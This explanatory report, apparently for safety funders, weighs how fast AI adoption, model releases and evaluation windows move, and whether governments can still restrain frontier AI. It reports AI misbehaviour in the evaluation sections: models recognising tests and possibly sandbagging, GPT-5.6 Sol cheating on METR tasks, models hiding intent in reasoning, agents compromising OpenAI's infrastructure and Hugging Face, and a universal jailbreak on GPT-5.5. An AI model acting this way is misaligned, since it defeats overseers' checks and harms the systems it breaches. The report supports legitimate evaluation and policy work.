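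The bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then widened the question to "any of its business functions", which includes marketing, accounting and administration. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note explaining that this used to be called AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced that change to a presidential order.

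The earlier figures below come from the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), and the rest come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census data.

| Question | Period | US firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | Early 2025 | About 7% |
| | Autumn 2025 | About 10% |
| AI in any business function | To 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
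| | To 26 July 2026 | 21.8% |
| | To 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| "SI" in any business function | To 18 October 2026 | 24.2% |
| | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

Measured with the same question, adoption rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in ten and a half months, an increase of 42%. Comparing figures from before and after the question changed makes adoption appear to grow two and a half times in about a year, from 10% to 25%. Economists at the St. Louis Fed attribute the jump from 10% to 17% to the new question.

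Whether adoption is speeding up depends on whether growth is measured proportionally or in percentage points. Under the old question, use grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, and proportional growth has since slowed. Growth in percentage points has accelerated, from 3.9 points in that year to 7.3 in the shorter period since. The old and new questions cover different uses, so neither comparison is like for like, and an applicant can cite whichever measure sounds more alarming.

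The change in wording distorts comparisons between industries even more. Allen found that the new wording raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. An applicant working on AI in factories could report in good faith that use had more than doubled within weeks.

The latest rewording seems to have confused people. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in one survey, though nobody has established that the new name was the cause. The small fall in "yes" answers, from 24.6% to 24.2%, is therefore poor evidence of a pause. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose slightly, from 27.2% to 28.1%.

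Short dips have misled people before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI use falling at companies with 250 or more employees. Willison redrew the chart a year later. Under the broader question, AI use at companies of that size had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October.

The bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, which is useful for planning. Their forecasts used to be poor. In the third quarter of 2023 firms expected use to grow by over a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025 their forecasts were close, with over 20% expecting to use AI and just over 21% doing so, according to TechInformed's report on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. More recently, firms may have slightly underestimated their use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With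 at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% expected to use AI in surveys up to early May, and that actual use had passed that range by early October.

Beyond six months, a funder has to extrapolate. If adoption keeps rising at its pace since November 2025, about eight percentage points a year, a project funded now with a two-year lead time would deliver its results when roughly 41% of American firms used AI. That may or may not be too late, because nobody has identified a level of adoption at which safeguards stop being practical. The adoption figures therefore can't establish a deadline by themselves, and the applicant has to explain what becomes harder as adoption rises.

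### Trial, regular use and dependence

Which changes become harder to make depends mostly on how firms and people use AI. Trying a tool once doesn't commit anyone to it. Regular use creates habits and some political support. The window for change closes when firms and people depend on AI, because removing it or changing it substantially would then be expensive, which gives firms and voters a strong reason to resist.

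The Census figures don't separate light use of AI from heavy use, since a firm that used it once in two weeks counts the same as one that depends on it. Counts of ChatGPT's weekly users have the same weakness, because they include people who ask for one recipe a week.

Surveys also differ in what they count, which explains why credible figures for the United States in late 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%. The lowest figure is the share of firms that had adopted AI. Allen reports that 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some kind of AI. The 78% figure is much higher than the 18% mainly because large firms use AI more and employ more people. Only 12% of workers used generative AI every day, which is the closest of these measures to dependence.

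Other evidence suggests that dependence was still shallow at the start of 2026. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. A firm that has gained nothing measurable from AI shouldn't lose much from a restriction on it. Using a supplement to the Census survey, Kathryn Bonney and colleagues similarly found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

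The gap persisted later in the year. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme in August 2026, and 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024. But only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, as The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports. These owners chose to attend a business course, so they are probably keener on new tools than most.

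A survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, suggests the opposite. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* reports that among small businesses that use AI, 78% said limiting their access would slow their growth and 75% said it would hurt their profits. The Chamber has an interest in that result, and owners lose nothing by answering yes to a hypothetical question. But even if they are wrong, owners who expect a restriction to hurt them will lobby against it, so a window for legislation could close before businesses actually depend on AI.

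Adoption also varies widely around the national average. Bonney and colleagues found adoption of 50–60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. According to Kent Applied, nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. Someone who wants to influence how banks use AI may have much less time than someone working on nursing homes, so each should cite the figure for their own sector.

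None of the business surveys is much use for judging AI companions. Allen reports that about half the population used generative AI outside work in November 2025, but that figure includes uses such as homework and holiday planning. An applicant worried about emotional dependence would need to know how many hours people spend with a companion and what happens when they try to stop.

### Can governments act after a technology has spread?

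Governments have often managed to restrict a product after it was widely adopted. American drivers had been using leaded petrol for about half a century when the government began to phase it out in the 1970s. The phase-out took more than 20 years, ending with a ban for road vehicles in 1996, but it worked because unleaded petrol did the same job and people could go on driving. Acting late mattered mostly because lead harmed people in the meantime, above all children.

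Asbestos was harder to control because bans stopped new uses but left the old material in the walls and roofs of existing buildings, where owners still have to manage it or pay for its removal. These two cases can't show how often late control fails, since governments did eventually control both technologies. They do suggest that the share of people using something is a poor guide to how hard it will be to change. Late control is much easier when a substitute exists and harder when the product stays in place after the law changes.

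A company that runs a companion chatbot can change it for every user at once, so a rule about how it speaks to children could take effect quickly even after millions of children had started using it. But a hospital that has rebuilt its records, staffing and billing around one AI system would find a change slow and expensive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists society's dependence on AI among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain it, and rates that dependence as difficult to reverse but not "almost impossible".

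The case for hurrying is stronger when many users have to change together. If thousands of companies build agents that interact through a shared protocol, and it turns out to be unsafe, no company can fix it alone. The $10 million multi-agent call could usefully fund research on such protocols while few companies rely on them.

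## Model release schedules and the time left for evaluation

AI companies release new models so often that evaluators can run short of time in two ways. The *access period* is the time an outside evaluator has with a model before its release, usually days or weeks. The *shelf life* of a test or its results is the time before newer models make them out of date. Applicants can cite either as a reason to hurry, but a grant will rarely arrive in time to help once an access period has begun, and a short shelf life can be a reason not to fund a project.

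### How long outsiders get with a model

Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), companies often let outside organisations test it for dangerous abilities or behaviour. There is only patchy public information on how long this *pre-deployment evaluation* lasts.

In February 2025, METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its release, according to a METR note that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Two months later, METR also had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It used only simple *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and expected that more effort would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. Rushed testing therefore tends to underestimate a model's capabilities, which is more dangerous than overestimating them.

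Evaluators may not be able to use the whole access period. METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a newer one on 7 November. It learned on 11 November that the newer version was final, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November, and the report came out on 19 November. METR describes this as a two-week evaluation, but its published results for the final version all date from after the bug notice, so it had at most a week to collect them.

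Some checks were incomplete. METR examined the model's written reasoning in 81 runs and hoped to cover all the main runs in future evaluations. It also reviewed failed runs by hand, which is slow, and found that seven tasks were faulty. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, a change well within the margin of error. METR relied on OpenAI's assurances about how the model had been trained and did not verify them.

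In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert testing. A universal jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Even a brief test can therefore be valuable, but checking the repair needed a second period of access.

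The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar criticism of Anthropic in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complaining that the company was releasing models only a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days. He objected more to the process than to the model, and thought he would probably have supported the release after proper testing.

Even the two months that Open Philanthropy allowed for a grant decision in 2025 is several times as long as any of these access periods. Applicants who wait until a company offers access can't expect to have the money before the release, so they need to have the staff, software and computing budget already in place.

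The release date may also be the wrong deadline for evaluation. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch. METR reached a similar view while testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It concluded that a traditional pre-release test could never determine whether further training would teach models to hide misconduct better, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

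### The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to its models, training and safety practices. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. If companies kept these promises, the access period would no longer limit the chosen evaluators, because they would be inside the company before, during and after each release.

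Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access |
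| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run at first |
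| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has largely done what it promised, but so far for only one evaluator, METR. METR's staff have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

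OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the organisation does not have access comparable to an employee's and may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

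Whether staff feel free to cooperate with outside evaluators is also in dispute. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations and their research questions, but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from the September promise. That criticism seems fair, though the programme had barely started and OpenAI could still widen it.

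Longer access seems to produce a different kind of evidence. METR needed 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data to find that the company's progress had sped up, and it could not have learned this from a week with a finished model.

### Nine to eleven changes of leader per grant

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a capabilities index. It found that the lead on this index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

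Suppose a funder takes three to six months to decide on a grant, and the project then takes 12 months. If each model leads for seven weeks, a proposal to study today's best model would deliver its results 15 to 18 months (65 to 78 weeks) later, after the lead had changed hands roughly nine to eleven times. Even with a one-month decision and a three-month project, the lead would change hands two or three times.

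The sum exaggerates how quickly results lose their value, since a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, and people go on using older models. How long a result stays useful also depends on what the evaluator found. If a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, more capable models probably can too, unless their safeguards are better. But a model's failure to do something dangerous is little evidence that a stronger model released two months later would also fail.

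A reassuring result can quickly become outdated. METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and was still revising its review after late April. It noted that its conclusions covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model.

Evaluators can keep a result useful for longer by adding a forecast. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it asked whether the model was already dangerous and whether OpenAI could reach a dangerous level within six months. It estimated how fast time horizons had been growing, assumed that OpenAI might have had similar models internally 60 days earlier, and took a pessimistic value from the resulting range. This gave a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR judged that even 20 hours would be too short for a model to cause the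 disasters METR was considering.

The projection was useful for more than one model, but METR excluded breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power, and covered only OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, not far below METR's pessimistic bound for OpenAI's models as of April.

Benchmarks stay useful longer than individual results, though sometimes only slightly. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the set *saturated*, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to tell the best models apart.

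ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, lasted an even shorter time. The best score was below 1% at its release in March 2026. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing long tasks. The organisation behind the benchmark found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Whether ARC-AGI-3 was still a useful test after six months depends on which software one thinks is fair.

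Applicants seeking funding to build a benchmark have to allow for the time it takes to build. Suppose a team had started work in July 2025 on a test as hard as FrontierMath Tier 4 and finished it a year later. If models had improved on it as fast as they did on Tier 4, it would have been useful for about two months. Applicants should say how difficult they expect the test to be for the models available at launch, and how they will add harder questions later.

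### When a method stops working

Some applicants make the broader claim that a whole method of studying AI will soon stop working, so researchers must use it while they can. This is plausible for at least three methods, but it supports different grants for each.

Behavioural tests work best when the model can't distinguish them from ordinary use. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise METR's tasks as tests, and had no good way to rule out that the model was deliberately doing badly. METR found no sign of this, but might not have been able to detect it.

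Better tests can delay the problem. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that replays earlier conversations with a new model to estimate how it will behave after release. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, the method made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested and exposed one form of cheating before release (AI Brief, *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting*, 2026). The method needs a large store of real conversations, which most outside evaluators lack, so a grant to copy it may be useless without the company's cooperation.

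Evaluators also read *reasoning traces*, the text that many models write while working through a problem. A company can spoil this evidence by penalising a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning, because the model may learn to hide them. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI avoided such training and that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly easy to see. METR might become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

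Traces may stop being informative, and no one knows when. This is a reason to collect and study them now rather than plan a study that depends on them in 2029. The applicant should also name a sign that the window is closing, such as a company changing how it trains its models or evaluators finding that traces often leave out what a model is doing.

Models can also become too capable for a set of tasks to measure. In November 2025, METR tried to estimate the longest time horizon its tasks could still measure. It took the best result any model had achieved on each task and combined these into the results of one hypothetical model. That model had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks METR suspected were faulty. METR was still confident that its tasks could measure models that were meaningfully better.

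Seven months later they no longer could, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, which made its score very uncertain. The score was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable. Its best evidence that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models came from the general trend and from other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

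Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. The model's scores had roughly reached the level at which the company could no longer easily rule out a dangerous level of automated research. Anthropic then relied mainly on impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, according to the *System Card* (2026). None of them thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, though some thought it already could with better scaffolding. METR cited its own research showing that such surveys often give poorly calibrated answers.

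Money can help most directly with ceilings, because it can fund harder tasks like those METR added in its November 2026 update. But harder tasks cost more, because METR usually has to pay people to complete each one first, and a week-long task takes at least a week of an expert's time. A grant for a task set should therefore include money to maintain and extend it.

### Release dates are weak deadlines

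An applicant may want to finish a project before a particular model comes out, but outsiders rarely know the release date, and companies can change it.

OpenAI changed its plans repeatedly in 2026. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on Astra after tests suggested that the model might have advanced hacking abilities. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. A project timed to influence that release would have lost its deadline a few weeks beforehand.

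Postponing a release gives some evaluators more time, but the company can keep using the model internally and move its computers to other work. In the week after OpenAI's August restrictions, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by about 59%, while the amount for other models rose by about 17%, which offset most of the drop, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. One week is a small sample, but it is a good reason not to assume that pausing one model slows the rest of a company's work.

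Deadlines can also be too firm for evaluators. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although the UK institute had not been able to verify the final safeguards. Such deadlines are especially difficult for projects that need a grant before they can start, because applicants cannot predict the release date when they plan the work or delay it if they need more time to test.

### What to fund when models change this quickly

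Testing a model is most useful when the results can change its release. The UK institute's six hours of testing GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. Tests also reveal weaknesses in the testing methods, as METR's work on Sol did. But an organisation that already has the staff can pay for such a test from its general budget. A separate grant would usually arrive too late, and the results might be out of date before the funder read the final report.

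Research on methods suits a grant's timetable better than model-specific tests do. For example, a way of detecting whether a model recognises tests can be useful for several generations of models. The applicant should try the method on more than one model during the project and explain what would have to change for the next. A method that works only with one company's software or on one model's peculiarities is effectively a model-specific test, even if it is funded for longer.

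METR's own priorities have shifted from evaluating individual models toward assessing risks at AI companies. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine METR model evaluations from 2025 and only two from 2026. In 2026 METR also carried out two larger assessments of risks at AI companies, each lasting about two months or more. METR may have had several reasons for the change, but these assessments cover safeguards, incidents and internal use of AI, which don't start afresh with every model.

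Standing evaluation teams are the most likely to be ready when companies grant access to a model, and some of these teams depend on donors. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and office space. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has discussed trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding, but pays Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Without philanthropic or public money, much of this work would go to firms that the AI companies pay.

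There are serious objections to relying on these teams. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the people it assesses, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. More money could fix the first problem and perhaps reduce the second by paying for rival evaluators, but it can't fix the third, which probably needs a law. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also concedes that embedded evaluators may not achieve much if companies ignore their findings. A funder can reduce its risk by supporting teams that would still have useful work if a company withdrew access, such as Transluce, which also investigates incidents and builds public tools.

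The OpenAI pilots show which timing claims would be credible. Transluce announced its pilot on 13 November, with six weeks of access starting in early December. A funder that began reviewing an application that day and took three months would have decided in mid-February, about a month after the access ended, so urgency was no reason to fund the pilot through that process. But Transluce and OpenAI also intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, and had not settled the details in November. If Transluce could show that it needed to hire two more people before agreeing to the wider scope, a funder would have a specific opportunity, an approximate date and a reason why money in the summer would be too late.

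## Arguments that governments are losing the chance to act

An evaluation that finds a model dangerous is of little use if no government can act on it. Several researchers argue that governments are losing the ability to act, which would make some work on AI policy urgent.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most detailed case. He asks whether major governments could still restrain frontier AI development if they came to see it as unacceptably risky. He has also co-written a paper on the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI work, so he is hardly neutral about the option he wants to preserve. But a government that doesn't want a halt now could still value being able to order one later.

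### What governments would need in order to restrain AI

In the regime Barnett has in mind, governments would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, or *compute*. To enforce the ban, they would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would undermine the limit. Each country would let its rivals check that it was complying. People could keep using existing models.

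The regime concentrates on training because it is easier to police than the use of finished models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while the finished model can run on a few. The numbers that training produces, called *weights*, fit into about a terabyte of storage for the largest open models. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy of a model has been deleted. A government that waited until a dangerous model existed would therefore have to monitor much smaller computers.

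Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Cheating on chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Limits on training compute | | Training spread over many small sites; failed research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new methods, including more compute when a model runs |
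| Dangerous models | | | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that runs without human help |
| Politics | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, but they follow a sensible pattern. Everything in the last column is knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Three of the five political obstacles are reversible, since a government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year.

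Some pathways can also lead to others. According to Barnett, eight of the other 14 could directly lead to someone training a "catastrophically dangerous" model. He uses the term broadly, to include models that could help build a catastrophic system or that someone could modify into one.

Barnett's argument matters most for policies that need a high degree of certainty about who is training which models. He acknowledges that it matters less for rules based on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports, so an applicant drafting a liability bill needs a different reason for urgency.

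### How the spread of chips would close the window

Today most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the most powerful chips. Governments could probably find most of those chips if they wanted to.

Several things could change that. Smugglers leave no sales records for investigators to follow. Countries that reject the regime could build up large stocks of chips, and governments that expect a ban could hoard them beforehand. Armed forces may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, in which case even a government that was complying couldn't prove it.

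The number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips and inspectors can't find 1% of them. By Barnett's figures, those 100,000 chips would be enough to train a frontier model if someone brought them together. If the total then grows to 50 million and the missing share falls to 0.5%, inspectors can find a larger share of the chips, but 250,000 are missing.

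Barnett rates this pathway as difficult to reverse in his table, but writes in the text that widespread proliferation might be "effectively irreversible". The milder rating seems better, because chips age and fail, and Barnett thinks that tracking new ones is considerably easier than finding those already sold. A government that started late could still track every later generation while the chips it had missed lost value.

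His main remedy is to build location tracking that owners can't switch off into the next generation of chips. He would also restrict small buyers' direct purchases and have them rent computing power over the internet instead. Funders have an unusually good reason to support research on location tracking now rather than later, because nobody can build a tracker into a chip that has left the factory. Each generation sold without one adds to the stock that inspectors have to find by other means.

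### How algorithmic progress would close it

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. As it falls, a fixed limit on compute permits increasingly capable models, so governments have to keep lowering the limit. Eventually people can train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

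Suppose a dangerous model first becomes possible with 100,000 chips, and the regime ignores clusters of 100 chips or fewer. The compute requirement has to fall a thousandfold before someone can train the model unseen. That takes a little over six years if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, and about 20 months if it falls by a factor of 60. Better chips or longer training runs would shorten both periods.

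This range is too wide to set a deadline for a grant. A four-year project would finish well in time at one end of the range and more than two years late at the other. Governments could extend the period by monitoring smaller clusters, but each time they did, they would have to inspect many more owners. If a single consumer graphics card became enough, Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably be infeasible.

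Governments could also slow progress by restricting research. Barnett believes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restriction of this kind. Officials might track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which is conceivable because few people can advance the frontier. This would fail if those people moved to an uncooperative country, or if AI systems did the research. METR found that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent speedup, which suggests that AI's role in research is already weakening the case for relying on interviews.

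### The "governance window" while large developers lead

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) describes a related "governance window", the period when large developers' models are much better than widely available ones. During this period, regulators can aim their rules at a few companies, and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before they become common.

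The researchers compare two imaginary developers. One always spends $1,000 on training a model. The other starts with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (2.8), so *effective compute*, which counts all these gains, grows 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one. A model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as effective compute *C* rises:

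loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of whatever loss remains above that floor. The large developer pulls ahead at first because its compute grows faster, but its gains shrink as it nears the floor, and the small developer starts to catch up. The lead peaks when

*t* = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.6) ≈ 3.3 years

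Here *t* is the time since the date when the small budget was enough to build a leading model. An older estimate of how loss falls with compute gives about ten years.

The researchers calculate that $1,000 was enough in 2017. On that basis, the lead over a developer with $1,000 to spend peaked around 2020, five years before they published. When they compare the best models with small ones of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the peak falls in about 2027. Anyone who cites this window therefore has to say which small developers they mean. The decline is also gradual, and with the $1,000 budget the formula still gives half the peak lead in 2026.

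In the same model, the small developer falls further behind in time even as the gap in quality shrinks. It takes about 1.9 years to achieve the growth in effective compute that the large developer achieves in a year, so it matches the frontier of year 3 nearly three years late and the frontier of year 6 more than five years late. For a regulator worried about one dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, the delay is the better measure, because a cheap model with that ability is dangerous however much better the leading models are.

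Most people only want to run a model, though, not train one. Gundlach and colleagues predict that this gap will close much faster, because they assume the size of model that a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year. Test scores for cheap commercial models support this prediction. The researchers' evidence on training is inconclusive, and the largest gap they observed, in 2023–2024, came earlier than their model predicts. They are also unsure whether their model applies when AI learns from data it generates itself, or in contests where a small advantage decides the winner.

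The window can even be an argument for speeding up AI. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that if a safety-minded organisation invested heavily, it would have more time for safety research before others caught up. They also warn that this lead would let a small group accumulate power.

### Slow institutions and early precedents

Some windows of opportunity for governments have little to do with chips. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from an argument for waiting. If people build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and it does what they intend, they could leave most other problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some work, such as searching for new drugs by hand, where the benefit of working today is mostly limited to the time before AI can search faster.

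MacAskill and Moorhouse think other opportunities will close before such AI arrives, partly because early agreements set precedents. Governments are currently settling norms on autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. If they are right about the date, a grant with a two-year lead time is too late for those negotiations.

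Another reason is that institutions are slow. Treaties can take years to negotiate, even with AI's help. Officials need time to learn about the subject. Political terms last years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken office well before.

Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share. Even before then, the bargain works only if both sides believe that the winner would have to keep it.

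*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) draws a similar lesson from the history of the internet. The American engineers who designed the internet's early protocols expected a small, trusted community to use them. Researchers were warning about security by 1976, and in 1988 a graduate student released a self-spreading program that compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents but left the underlying weaknesses alone. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that those weaknesses were effectively locked in by 2002.

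"Policy windows do not remain open indefinitely," they write, but they say only that the opportunity for AI *may* not last, and they are uncertain whether the people who fear the most extreme risks are right. The internet case is good evidence that early designs persist, but weaker evidence that a government acting in 1976 would have chosen the right remedy. The cost of the delay is also unclear, because the report mentions "millions of dollars" a year and then losses of 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

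### Building capacity before choosing rules

People who want governments to hold back also cite the internet. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) think the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better than its attempts to regulate ahead of events. Both views can be right, since Bommasani and colleagues criticise the design of a government network, while Winter and Bullock defend restraint towards private companies.

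Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, which published the official version under the full title *Radical Optionality: Governing Transformative AI Under Uncertainty*. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), the institute's April announcement, lists the essay's four assumptions:

- Transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
- Nobody knows much about what it will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
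- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Governments will take years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The last assumption makes the matter urgent because governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. Winter and Bullock warn that if this work starts only when the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". A philanthropic funder has to allow for two delays, because its grantee must first persuade a government, which must then build the capacity to act. If persuasion takes one year and building takes four, a grant made today will help only if the danger arrives after 2031.

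Winter and Bullock would use those years to build capacity and hold off on detailed rules, because early rules can lock in mistakes. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, changing the threshold would have required another law.

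The DeepSeek figure leaves out earlier experiments, and the bill would still have covered the most expensive models, but within a year the bill would have missed a capable, cheap model. This is another example of the Collingridge dilemma, specifically of how little regulators know when they act early.

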